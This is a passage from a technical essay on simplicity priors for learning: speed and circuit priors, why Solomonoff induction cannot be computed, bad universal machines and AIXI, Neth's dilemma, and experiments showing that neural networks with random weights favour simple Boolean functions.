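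A mild penalty on running time also preserves most of the error bound from the previous section. Suppose a program of L bits prints the first n bits of the data in at most n² steps. Its weight under the prior of Filan and colleagues is then at least 2⁻ᴸ ÷ n², so the learner's total log loss is at most L + 2 log₂ n. With L = 1,000 and a million predictions, the bound is about 1,040 bits instead of 1,000. If the program needs 2ⁿ steps, the bound becomes L + n, which is worse than the loss from guessing at random. Filan and colleagues prove a related result for random sources whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They obtain the bound for Schmidhuber's prior only when the source is deterministic.

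A heavier charge brings programs close to circuits. The measure KT adds the running time itself to the length, instead of its logarithm. It also counts only the time needed to look up one bit of the output, just as a circuit computes one answer at a time. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates bounds by Eric Allender and colleagues between KT and circuit size s for a function of m bits:

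s ≤ C × KT² × (KT² + m)

KT ≤ C × s² × (log s + log m)

where C is a constant. Whenever one measure is huge compared with every power of m, so is the other. The bounds are too loose to compare two particular hypotheses, though. A KT of 1,000 allows circuits of about a trillion gates, even before multiplying by C. Wyeth and Sturtivant doubt that the two measures capture the same idea.

Writers on AI safety often use "speed prior" for this whole group. *Musings on the Speed Prior* applies the name to combinations of circuit size and depth as well as of running time and program length. Anyone making an argument about "the speed prior" needs to specify which one they mean, because the order of A and B above changes from row to row.

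### Are networks more like circuits?

Kaarel Hänni, who works on the theory of neural networks, prefers circuits to programs as the ideal to compare networks with. He points out that networks are already circuit-like, and that a function can easily have a small program but no small circuit, because the program may run for a long time. He doubts that anyone will connect networks to programs as precisely as one might hope to connect them to circuits. Wyeth and Sturtivant go further and describe deep learning as a search over circuits, at least for networks that classify their inputs.

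A network that passes its input once through a fixed series of layers resembles a circuit. It performs the same additions and multiplications in the same order for every input, and it never loops. Computers store the numbers with limited precision, so logic gates could carry out each operation. Such a network cannot repeat a 500-gate operation a million times unless it has room for all the copies or there is a shorter way to compute the result.

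Nora Belrose, who co-wrote the 2024 essay against counting arguments, rejects the comparison. In her view, training searches over the weights of a single arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, not over programs or circuits of varying size. She concludes that Solomonoff induction, speed priors and circuit priors don't apply.

Her description of training is accurate. A network that has learned to return 0 for every input does as much arithmetic as one of the same architecture that has learned parity, so the amount of computation doesn't favour the simpler function. But a fixed size doesn't rule out a bias towards simplicity, as the argument from unread bits showed for programs of equal length. The fixed architecture doesn't settle whether simple functions likewise leave many of a network's weights free, or whether gate count is the right measure of simplicity.

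Defenders of the circuit prior still have to supply this argument. In *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, Hänni divides the task into two open problems. The first is to show that picking uniformly among all circuits up to some maximum size works like a prior that favours small circuits. The argument from unread bits works for programs, but he doesn't know how to extend it to circuits. He suspects the claim may fail if the maximum is too large or the circuits are of the wrong type. The second problem is to show that drawing a network's weights at random resembles drawing a circuit uniformly.

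Hänni adds that a solution should not apply to every combination of architecture and weight prior. Many combinations probably generalise badly, so an argument that all of them generalise well would have a false conclusion. His example is a standard way of making networks infinitely wide, in which learning appears to be more like fitting a polynomial than searching for a small circuit. He describes the calculations behind this example as loose.

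Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, have since made part of the connection. They prove that, under one scaling of the weights, a Bayesian network can learn a function from an amount of data polynomial in the number of input bits exactly when a network of polynomial size can compute it. The theorem supports circuit size over program length as the measure of complexity, but it cannot determine which of two functions with polynomial-size circuits has higher prior probability. They also do not claim that training algorithms find the Bayesian solution.

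Belrose's side would need evidence that circuit size is a poor predictor of what networks learn, such as functions with small circuits that trained networks rarely find, or functions with large circuits that they find easily. "Copy the input" in the tiny network is a small-scale example. A similar example in networks of realistic size would be much stronger evidence against the circuit prior than the fixed architecture is.

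Circuits may also be the wrong ideal for networks that reuse their weights. A language model that writes out its reasoning runs the same network in a loop, once for each word or word fragment. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studies networks that apply one block of layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. He proves that the smallest total size of the weights that can compute a function grows at the same rate as K divided by log K, where K is the length of the function's shortest program. Such a network can repeat a step a million times with one set of weights, just as a program can repeat one set of instructions in a loop.

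## Why neither learner can be built, and whether that matters

No algorithm can carry out Solomonoff induction, even with unlimited time. The circuit prior avoids this problem because every circuit finishes after a fixed number of gates, but computing with it takes far too long. The theory also leaves open which universal machine Solomonoff induction should use and which formula for circuit size the circuit prior should use. Dealing with one of these problems may leave the others unresolved.

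### Putnam's diagonal proof

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce inductive reasoning to a formal logic. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives a short version of the proof.

Take any predictor p that an algorithm can compute, and build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, run p on the bits so far. If p gives a 1 a probability below 1/2, make the next bit a 1, and otherwise make it a 0. Each bit then has a probability of at most 1/2 under p, so p loses at least one bit of log loss on every prediction and never does better than guessing. But the sequence is computable, because a program can print it by running p and doing the opposite. That program is only slightly longer than the code for p. (If the algorithm can only approximate p's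 probabilities, estimates accurate to 0.01 are enough, and each bit then has a probability of at most 0.51.)

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple case. After k ones in n bits, it gives a probability of (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) that the next bit is 1. Before any data, this probability is 1/2, so the first bit of the sequence is 0. The probability then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1. That returns the probability to 1/2, so the third bit is 0. Continuing this way gives the very simple sequence 010101….

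Adding a program that prints 010101… to the hypotheses would fix the rule's failure on that sequence, but the new predictor is also computable, so it fails on a different one. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the competing predictor in this construction needs about as much computing time as the one it outperforms. Systematically adding such competitors to the mixture makes the mixture much slower, and a new competitor of the same kind still outperforms it.

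Solomonoff induction succeeds on every computable sequence, as its error bound shows. If an algorithm could compute its predictions, Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence on which those predictions fail, so no such algorithm exists. This proof doesn't apply to the circuit prior, which only covers functions with a fixed number of input bits. Such a function has finitely many inputs, so no infinite sequence of failures can arise.

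### What approximation from below delivers

An algorithm can approach the prior M(x) from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two such values, M(x1) ÷ M(x), which can rise or fall while both values rise. Suppose the programs found so far contribute 4 units to x1 and 4 to x0, so the probability of a 1 is 50%. The next program adds 12 units to x0, and the probability falls to 20%. A later one adds 32 units to x1, and it rises to 69%. In general, nobody can tell whether another such program is still to come.

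Sterkenburg proves that no algorithm can approach the predictions themselves from below. If one could, we could use it to build a sequence that starts with a run of 1s. An endless sequence of 1s is computable, so at some point the predictor must give the next 1 a probability above 1/2, and the algorithm will eventually confirm this. We then write a 0 there, start another run of 1s, and repeat the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor favours the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts its guarantee. Algorithmic estimates of the predictions do converge, but a later estimate need not be more accurate than an earlier one.

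Anyone who wants a prediction has to stop at some estimate. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's proof applies to it. The stopped learner's error bound holds only relative to programs that fit within its limits.

### The cost of searching

Limiting programs to T bits and t steps makes the learner computable, because it can run each of the 2ᵀ possible strings for up to t steps and keep those that print the data. With T = 30 this takes about a billion runs. At a billion runs per second, T = 60 takes about 37 years and T = 90 about 39 billion years. A 300-bit program is 38 bytes, roughly one short line of code, but T = 300 requires about 2 × 10⁹⁰ runs, more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

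Drawing strings at random doesn't avoid this work. A random string prints the data with probability M(x), so we would need about 1 ÷ M(x) draws to find one that fits. If M(x) is 2⁻³⁰⁰, that is again about 2³⁰⁰ draws. Searching in order of length and running time, as in Schmidhuber's procedure, finds a program of L bits that runs for t steps after roughly 2ᴸ × t steps of work. Very short programs are therefore feasible to find, but each extra bit doubles the work.

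Nobody has proved that a search of this size is unavoidable. A computer can quickly check whether a given program prints the data within a modest time limit, so finding a short program that does so is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. If P = NP, there is a fast way to find such a program, but most researchers believe that P and NP differ.

For circuits, the corresponding task is the minimum circuit size problem, which is to decide, given the complete table of a function's outputs and a number s, whether any circuit with at most s gates computes the function. It is also in NP, because one can test a proposed circuit on every row of the table. Complexity theorists have tried since the 1970s to determine whether it is NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A fast method for solving it would break the pseudorandom functions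 that cryptographers use. These functions look random but have fairly small circuits, whereas nearly all functions need very large ones, so the method would distinguish them from random functions.

A learner faces a different version of the problem, because it has only some rows of the table and must find the smallest circuit that fits them. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this version is NP-hard under randomized reductions. A full Bayesian learner must compute the total weight of all the circuits that fit, not just find one. Listing every circuit is infeasible, because there are at least about 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates.

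These hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out that some method, perhaps gradient descent, finds small circuits for most of the functions people want to learn.

### Bad universal machines

The invariance theorem limits the effect of changing the machine to a constant, but that constant can be larger than all the data anyone will ever collect. For example, we can build a machine V from an ordinary universal machine U. V reads its input until it finds a 1 or has read a million 0s. If it finds a 1, it copies the rest of its input to the output. Otherwise, it runs U on the rest. V is universal because it can run any program for U that has a million 0s added to the front. But nearly all of V's prior weight is on the hypothesis that the data are coin flips.

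If this learner receives a long run of 0s, then after 500,000 of them the coin-flip hypothesis has a weight of about 2^−500,000, while all other hypotheses together have at most 2^−1,000,000. So the learner still gives the next 0 a probability of almost exactly 50%, and it starts to favour 0 only after about a million bits.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that a bad machine can do permanent damage to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI applies a Solomonoff-style prior to environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, meaning a rule for picking actions, and any small positive number ε, one can define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the agent departs from it. The bad machine gives this environment 1/ε times the weight of the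 ordinary mixture of environments. As long as the agent follows the policy, both make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing from the policy has an expected reward below ε. The agent therefore follows the policy for as long as the ordinary mixture gives that policy an expected reward above ε.

For example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. The agent keeps to this policy and does worse than it would by guessing at random. The trap fails only if the agent gives no weight to rewards after the next one.

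Leike and Hutter calculate that, for ε = 0.001, about 10 extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the bad one. A learner that only predicts would therefore lose at most about 10 more bits in total by using the bad machine. For an agent, the same 10 bits can affect its behavior forever, because it never takes the actions that would correct its beliefs. So a change of machine affects conclusions about the ideal learner's total prediction error much less than conclusions about how an ideal agent acts.

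Attempts to single out a natural machine have failed so far. Markus Müller gave each machine a probability of simulating another, based on the length of the program required, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists. Requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine can simulate each other using short programs still leaves the reference machine to be chosen. Averaging over all universal machines doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that any such average is itself a Solomonoff prior for some universal machine, so we would have to choose the weights instead of the machine.

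### When an unreachable ideal is informative

A learner can be informative even if nobody can build it. Nobody can draw a perfect circle, but the formula for its circumference is useful for polygons because the error is known. The perimeter of a regular polygon with 100 sides is about 0.016% shorter than the circle through its corners, and doubling the number of sides cuts this error to about a quarter.

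The Solomonoff prior has no general error estimate of this kind, because such an estimate would let an algorithm compute M(x) to any accuracy, which Putnam's proof rules out. The circuit prior does have one, since all circuits with more than 100 gates together have a weight of less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and ignoring them changes the prior of any function by less than that. This helps only if some smaller circuit fits the data, and it doesn't reduce the computation needed to search the smaller circuits.

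An unreachable ideal can also set a limit on what is possible. No heat engine reaches the efficiency that Sadi Carnot calculated for a perfect one, but engineers use his result because no engine can exceed it. Solomonoff induction sets a similar limit, because no computable predictor can have a total loss lower than Solomonoff induction's by more than the length of that predictor's code. This limits the best possible performance but doesn't determine which of two hypotheses a particular network will learn.

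### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that the usual answers to two of these obstacles conflict. Defenders of Solomonoff induction say the choice of machine matters little because different Solomonoff predictors come to agree as data accumulate. They also say incomputability matters little because people can use computable approximations. But computable approximations of different predictors may never come to agree.

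The first answer relies on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two predictors assign zero probability to exactly the same events, their predictions will converge, except on a set of sequences to which both assign zero probability. Solomonoff predictors meet this condition (after rescaling to remove the gaps in M) because each dominates the others. Two computable predictors may not meet it, because one can give zero probability to a sequence that the other gives a positive probability. For example, any computable predictor gives zero probability to the infinite sequence that Putnam's construction produces for it, since it gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2.

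Suppose one predictor uses Laplace's rule, and a second puts half its weight on "010101… forever" and half on Laplace's rule. If the data are 010101…, the second soon becomes almost certain of each new bit, while Laplace's rule stays close to 50% forever. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart which shows that if one predictor gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the one that allows the event must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

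Every computable predictor rules out at least one computable sequence. Accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences as one another would therefore exclude some computable pattern in advance. Neth objects that Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

The argument shows that the choice of machine can matter indefinitely for learners that people can build, but not that useful approximations often disagree. If two approximations both give positive weight to the true source of the data, their predictions converge to that source's predictions, and so to each other. The two predictors in the example keep disagreeing only because Laplace's rule has no hypothesis for alternating bits. Long-run agreement would also be of limited use for trained networks, because they see a finite amount of data. Neth notes that convergence in the limit doesn't determine what to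 predict in the short run.

### Is every learner an approximation?

Sterkenburg asks whether Solomonoff induction could still serve as an ideal for machine learning, either describing where the field is heading or giving researchers a goal. He thinks the description is empty because any computable learner fits it. For any such learner, we can design a universal machine on which it is the only program that runs within some limit on length and time. Applying those limits to Solomonoff induction on that machine then gives exactly that learner. By this standard, a lookup table and a coin flip approximate Solomonoff induction as well as a neural network does. Sterkenburg makes a similar objection to experiments that link randomly drawn networks to the Solomonoff prior.

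This argument depends on choosing the machine after the learner. If we instead fix the machine and the limits first, for example to Python programs of up to 50 characters that finish within a second, then those programs, weighted by length, make definite predictions that a network may or may not match. So the claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction has no content in its general form, but a version that specifies the machine and the limits is a testable claim about one particular inductive bias.

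His case against using the theory as a goal is harder to answer. Solomonoff induction looks like a gold standard because it succeeds universally, and every computable approximation loses that property. The theory also doesn't determine which approximations are better in the short term or which machine to use. In his view, arguing for a particular machine would amount to arguing for a particular inductive bias. The only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible. He recommends that researchers instead work out which biases their learners have and which kinds of data suit them.

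### Measuring length from what the learner already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues respond to the problem of machine choice by changing what program length measures. They give the universal machine a second input tape, which holds all the information the learner already has, and call the machine with this tape an information vantage point. A program can read from the tape, so its length reflects how much it adds to what the learner knows. For example, a program that prints *Hamlet* must contain the whole text in compressed form if the learner has no copy of the play, but needs only the file's location if the learner has a copy on disk.

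The same applies to programming languages. If the tape contains a Python interpreter, the learner can use any Python program by adding a short instruction to find and run the interpreter, which increases the total program length only slightly. The languages available to the learner are all on the tape, so the choice of underlying machine matters much less.

Their main theorem compares Solomonoff induction from this vantage point with any rival predictor. Let q be the contents of the tape and p the rival's code. Write L(q) for the total log loss on the data when Solomonoff induction has access to q, and L(p, q) for its loss when it also has access to p. The information that p provides about the data, beyond what q provides, is the amount by which p reduces the loss:

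I = L(q) − L(p, q)

The theorem is that L(q) exceeds the rival's loss by at most I, plus a constant that depends only on the underlying machine. First, a learner with access to p can run the rival with a short program, so L(p) is at most the rival's loss plus a constant. Second, a learner that also has q can ignore it, so L(p, q) is at most L(p) plus a constant. The rival's loss is therefore at least L(p, q) minus a constant, and subtracting it from L(q) gives at most I plus a constant.

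Suppose the data are 1,000 unpredictable coin flips. Solomonoff induction loses about 1,000 bits, while a rival whose code happens to contain the results loses nothing. The theorem allows this gap because the rival's code provides about 1,000 bits of information about the data. A second rival, whose code is just as long but contains the results of 1,000 unrelated flips, can have almost no advantage because its code provides almost no information about the data. The older bound uses the length of the rival's code, so it would allow both rivals an advantage of about 1,000 bits.

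Another theorem limits how anyone could obtain the first rival. If an r-bit program with access to q and random bits writes the rival's code, that code contains on average at most r bits of information about the data, plus a constant. A 200-bit program therefore can't produce rivals with an average advantage of much more than 200 bits, however long it runs.

This answers the problem of machine choice better than an appeal to the long run does, because it replaces an arbitrary choice with a question about what the learner knows. Some of the choice remains, since the arrangement of the tape still affects program length. With a number code that Ebtekar and colleagues describe, pointing to item 5 takes 5 bits and pointing to item 1,000,000 takes 39. If the two items are languages that favour different hypotheses, that 34-bit difference can decide between the hypotheses when there are few data.

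Neth's dilemma still applies to the theorem, because Solomonoff induction remains incomputable. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and present Solomonoff induction as the limit of learning with unlimited computation. They suggest that general-purpose AI systems can aim for the theorem's bound, at least against rivals that need far less computation than the systems themselves. But the theorem doesn't show that a network gets close to the bound, or that gradient descent favours programs that are short relative to the tape.

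### An approximation that people built

If the theory had never inspired a working system, that would count against it as an ideal for machine learning. Sterkenburg treats researchers' motives as an empirical question, and at least one group did set out to build an approximation. Neth cites *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), in which Joel Veness and colleagues presented their agent, MC-AIXI, as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI.

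Its predictor uses context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens had published in 1995 as a method of data compression. Each hypothesis is a tree that determines how many of the most recent bits matter for the next one. Each leaf of the tree stands for one recent history and keeps its own count of the 0s and 1s that followed it. With histories of up to nine bits there are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ such trees, more than the number of strings of 300 bits. The method nevertheless computes their exact weighted average, and it updates only ten values for each new bit. It can do this because the trees share their branches. At each point where a tree could split, the method computes

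value = ½ × (probability of the data if the tree stops here) + ½ × (value of one branch × value of the other)

and it works from the longest histories back to the root. Trees with fewer splits generally receive more weight, and dominance gives the same kind of guarantee as for Solomonoff induction. On a million bits, the method's total loss exceeds that of the best tree with eight leaves by at most about 91 bits, which includes the cost of learning the probabilities at each leaf.

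Veness and colleagues extended this method to environments that respond to an agent's actions, and combined it with a planner that tries out randomly sampled futures. The same agent learned several small games from experience, including noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. Researchers have since trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff induction.

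The theory therefore inspired a serious approximation, although the predictor that made it fast came from data compression. That predictor excludes nearly all the hypotheses in the Solomonoff prior. With nine-bit histories, for example, it cannot represent parity over a long input, even though a very short program can compute it. The guarantee of 91 bits depends on this restriction, because the method can compute the exact sum over hypotheses only when they are trees that share their branches.

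## Do randomly chosen weights favour simple functions?

Researchers can test whether the argument from unread bits extends to networks by repeatedly giving a network random weights and recording the function it computes. If the argument extends, functions with short programs should come up often.

### Drawing networks at random

Valle Pérez and colleagues started this line of work in 2018 with Boolean functions of seven bits. Seven bits have 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 output bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, so a uniform draw would pick any given one with probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. In 100 million uniform draws, the chance of seeing any function twice would be about 1 in 7 × 10²².

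Networks with random weights produce the same functions repeatedly. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues drew the weights of a ten-layer network 100 million times. Each hidden layer had 40 units, and a positive output counted as a 1. With ordinary settings, the frequencies roughly followed a curve on which the 1,000th most common function appears about 1,100 times.

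K can't be computed, so to test whether the common functions are simple, both groups estimated complexity with a method based on a compression algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It reads the 128 outputs in order and cuts them into "words", starting a new word whenever the string stops repeating something that came earlier. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading forwards and backwards, times 7 (log₂ 128). For example, 010101… has three words (0, then 1, then the rest, which only repeats), so its complexity is 21. The two constant functions get 7 by definition. The method exaggerates the complexity of the most complex strings, so its units are only roughly bits.

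Valle Pérez and colleagues studied networks with the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. They found that the frequency with which random weights produced a given function fell exponentially as that function's complexity rose. This held for many ways of drawing the weights.

### What the coding theorem implies for a network

The idea for this test came from Levin's coding theorem of 1974. Let P(x) be the probability that a universal machine fed with coin flips prints x and then stops. (The Solomonoff prior M(x) also counts outputs that continue after x.) The theorem states that

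2^−K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ C × 2^−K(x)

where C depends on the machine but not on x. The lower bound holds because the shortest program for x is one of the inputs that print it. The upper bound means that all the longer programs for x add at most a constant factor, so any output that appears often must have a short program.

The lower bound can fail for a network because a network is not a universal machine, so the shortest program for a function may not correspond to any setting of the network's weights. The upper bound is also in doubt. According to the 2023 preprint of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Levin's proof of it relies on P being uncomputable, but a network's prior is computable.

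A weaker upper bound does hold for networks. If a program can compute how often a network produces each function, it can give every function f a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits. A description of the network followed by this codeword is then a program for f. If the description takes D bits, then

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + D + c)

for some constant c. With seven inputs this is useless, because a program can simply list the 128 outputs, so K(f) is never much more than 128. If D is 1,000 bits, the bound is far above 1 for every function.

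Dingle, Camargo and Louis therefore proposed a practical version in 2018:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here K̃ is a computable estimate of complexity, such as the Lempel-Ziv measure, while a and b depend on the network and the estimate but not on f. When a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the maximum probability. No theorem guarantees that this formula holds for a network with useful values of a and b, so researchers have to check it by sampling weights at random.

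The formula also sets only a maximum probability for each function, so it implies that complex functions are rare, but simple functions can be rare too. The preprint gives the example of a function with five input bits whose list of outputs is 1001 repeated eight times. It returns 1 exactly when the last two bits are equal, which a single gate can compute. This function never appeared in 100 million draws, and trained networks had trouble learning it. This is a small piece of evidence for Belrose's side in the dispute over the circuit prior.

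The preprint uses an argument from Dingle and colleagues that functions far below the maximum have little probability in total, because only unusually simple weight settings produce them. A random draw of weights therefore usually produces a function near the maximum. But a particular simple function could still be rare, and step 4 requires predictions about particular functions.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

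Earlier experimenters could not vary the bias towards simple functions much, so they could not show that it was why networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues solved this by using tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. With tanh, the bias depends on the typical size of the random weights, σ_w.

In the ordered regime, the weights are small and each layer makes the signals from different inputs more alike. In the chaotic regime, the weights are large enough that each layer magnifies small differences, until the outputs for two similar inputs are almost unrelated. The preprint shows that as width, depth and σ_w all go to infinity, each output becomes an independent coin flip. Every function on m inputs then has probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the prior does not favour simple functions.

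The main comparison was between σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. Even at σ_w = 8, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This preference is too weak to offset the number of complex functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function has a weight proportional to 2^(−αK) and there are 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, their total weight is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). The table compares this total at three levels of complexity.

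| α | K = 30 | K = 60 | K = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 32,768 | about 1 billion |
| 0 (no bias) | 1 | about 1 billion | about 10¹⁸ |

A random draw has the same chance of landing at each level only when α = 1. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly even spread at σ_w = 1, but at σ_w = 8 most of the probability was on complex functions.

They then trained both kinds of network to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly gets half the test inputs wrong on average. On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 networks made many more errors than the σ_w = 1 networks. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both kinds did badly on the most complex ones. The σ_w = 1 networks usually learned a function simpler than the target,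 and the σ_w = 8 networks usually learned a more complex one. In another experiment, with 100 training inputs, the σ_w = 1 networks found no solutions with a complexity above about 70 in 10,000 samples, while the σ_w = 8 networks found none below about 70.

Changing σ_w also changes how training proceeds, so the difference in test error is evidence about the prior only if training roughly follows the prior, which is the assumption in step 3.

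If a network favours some functions, others must be rarer than in a uniform draw. There are only 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs, and the preprint shows that the σ_w = 1 network gives some of them a probability much lower than 1/65,536. Trained networks sometimes did worse than guessing on five-bit parity. Parity has a short program, and four XOR gates can compute it, so the network's bias here differs from what program length or circuit size would suggest.

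Mingard (2025) offers a measure of complexity that fits parity better in his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*. He studies a simplified network whose prior favours functions with a short disjunctive normal form, a list of AND conditions joined by OR. Parity of five bits needs 16 such conditions, the most that any function of five bits can need.

Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. They trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, and test error rose with both σ_w and depth. On the digits, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank when they randomised a quarter or half of the training labels, which makes the target more complex. They measured complexity on the digits by the share of images for which a small change can alter the network's answer. They knew of no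 study that had compared complexity measures on such images, so it is less clear than for Boolean functions that the result would hold under other measures.

### Ranking functions by frequency

In his thesis, Mingard also ranks functions from most to least common, which avoids having to choose a complexity measure. For many networks, a function's probability is roughly proportional to 1/rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The even spread at α = 1 leads to the same pattern. A function of complexity K then has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. If about 2ᴷ functions have complexity K or less, its rank is about 2ᴷ, so its probability is roughly proportional to 1/rank.

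Mingard tested fully connected and convolutional networks, a graph network and a transformer. He drew the weights 100 million times and recorded which of two labels each network gave to each of 20 or 100 inputs. For 20 inputs there are about a million possible labellings, and the law held for nearly all of them, except the few most common and the rarest. For 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰, so the draws reached only a tiny fraction, and the evidence for the rest is indirect. Probabilities must add to 1, so if the law holds for every rank, the probability at rank r must be roughly 1/(69r), apart from a correction for the few most common labellings. The measured values fit this well. If the probability were proportional to 1/r¹·¹ instead, the constant 1/69 would be about seven times larger.

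Zipf's law describes how quickly probabilities fall, but not which functions are common. If we reassigned the probabilities so that the rarest functions became the most common, the curve would stay the same. Mingard gives an example of a prior that follows the law while ignoring all structure in the inputs. He also found that fully connected, convolutional and residual networks ranked functions differently on the same images. He concludes that following Zipf's law is necessary but not sufficient for a good prior.

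Part of his argument that it is needed is a theorem about priors proportional to 1/rank^α. If α is below 1, some test error remains however large the problem gets, even if the prior ranks functions by how closely they match the right answer. For a learner that has seen half the inputs, his formula gives a minimum error of about 29% at α = 0.5 but only 0.2% at α = 0.9. A small departure from Zipf's law therefore adds little error in this best case. Real priors don't rank functions by how closely they match the right answer, so their errors can be much larger.

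Part of the bias may be a preference for giving the same answer to most inputs. Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that a single-layer network without a constant term is equally likely to produce any possible number of 1s. If this were true of all 129 possible counts of 1s among 128 outputs, "always 0" would have a probability of 1/129. About 2.4 × 10³⁷ functions have exactly 64 ones, so their average probability would be about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰, roughly a tenth of what it would be if all functions were equally likely. This effect alone would create an enormous preference for some functions, without any reference to programs. But it doesn't explain the whole bias, because Mingard and colleagues also found that 010101… was much more common than the average function with equally many 0s and 1s.

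### The bias depends on the architecture

The strength of the bias depends on design choices such as the activation function and the number of layers. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments on Boolean functions, increasing σ_w greatly weakened the bias of tanh networks but hardly affected ReLU networks. The 2019 paper proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks, each extra layer strengthens the bias towards functions that give the same answer for most inputs. In tanh networks with large weights, extra layers instead weaken the bias towards simple functions.

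Mingard found similar exceptions to Zipf's law. Single-layer networks with Boolean inputs had a flatter curve than the law predicts, and so did a ten-layer tanh network on images of digits. As σ_w rose, the tanh network's curve became flatter and its test accuracy fell.

Practitioners rarely use tanh networks with such large weights. Mingard suggests that designs with flatter priors may never have caught on because they learn poorly. If so, the bias towards simple functions is common partly because people kept the designs that had it. This supports Hänni's view that any explanation of the bias should apply only to some combinations of architecture and weight prior. Step 2 therefore has to be tested for each architecture, at the weight scale people use.

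### Does the link to Solomonoff add anything?

According to the preprint's supplement, Solomonoff induction and networks that favour simple functions are qualitatively similar in that both keep every hypothesis in principle and give exponentially more weight to simpler ones. Sterkenburg considers the measurements interesting and possibly significant, but he doubts that calling the network's prior a proxy for Solomonoff's is useful or even meaningful.

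He gives the same reasons against using Solomonoff induction as an ideal for machine learning in general. Here, they imply that a match with the Lempel-Ziv measure shows only that the network's bias resembles that of one type of compression algorithm, which doesn't by itself explain why the network succeeds.

He is right that the guarantees of Solomonoff induction don't carry over. The comparison is even weaker because the functions are so small. The truth table of a function of seven inputs is only 128 bits long, and changing the universal machine can easily shift K by more than that, so K has little definite meaning for a single function of this size.

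But the measured bias is an empirical finding. The Lempel-Ziv measure existed long before these experiments, so nobody designed it to fit the networks, and a network could fail the test. One did at σ_w = 8, where its bias towards simple functions was too weak to offset their small number. The preprint reports the same contrast between the two weight scales with two other measures, one based on the length of Boolean expressions and one on the balance of 0s and 1s. Sterkenburg's summary also describes only ReLU networks, whose bias doesn't depend much on how the weights are drawn. The tanh experiments provide better evidence because the researchers could change the bias and see test error change with it.

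Solomonoff's theory may still be a useful source of ideas. The idea of looking for probabilities that fall like 2⁻ᴷ came from Levin's theorem, and Sterkenburg accepts that coding theory may help to analyse the results. Mingard proves that, for complex strings, the probability version of Solomonoff's prior used in Levin's theorem approximately follows Zipf's law. But two priors that follow this law can still favour completely different functions, so an argument about networks should rely on the measured bias, not on Solomonoff's prior.

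### From small networks to language models

Experiments support step 2 well for small networks with ordinary settings, as long as "simple" is defined by the experiments' measures. The support is weaker when simplicity is measured by program length or circuit size, as parity and the function 1001… show.

Sampling can't directly test whether these results hold for much larger problems. With 100 million draws, researchers can't measure probabilities far below 10⁻⁸, and the functions people want networks to learn are much rarer than that. For example, Mingard considers 10,000 digit images sorted into two classes. Assuming that one of his error bounds is exact at σ_w = 1, he estimates that the correct labelling ranks about 2²⁷⁸ among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. If Zipf's law holds for some 80 orders of magnitude beyond what the draws can measure, random weights produce this labelling with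 a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁸.

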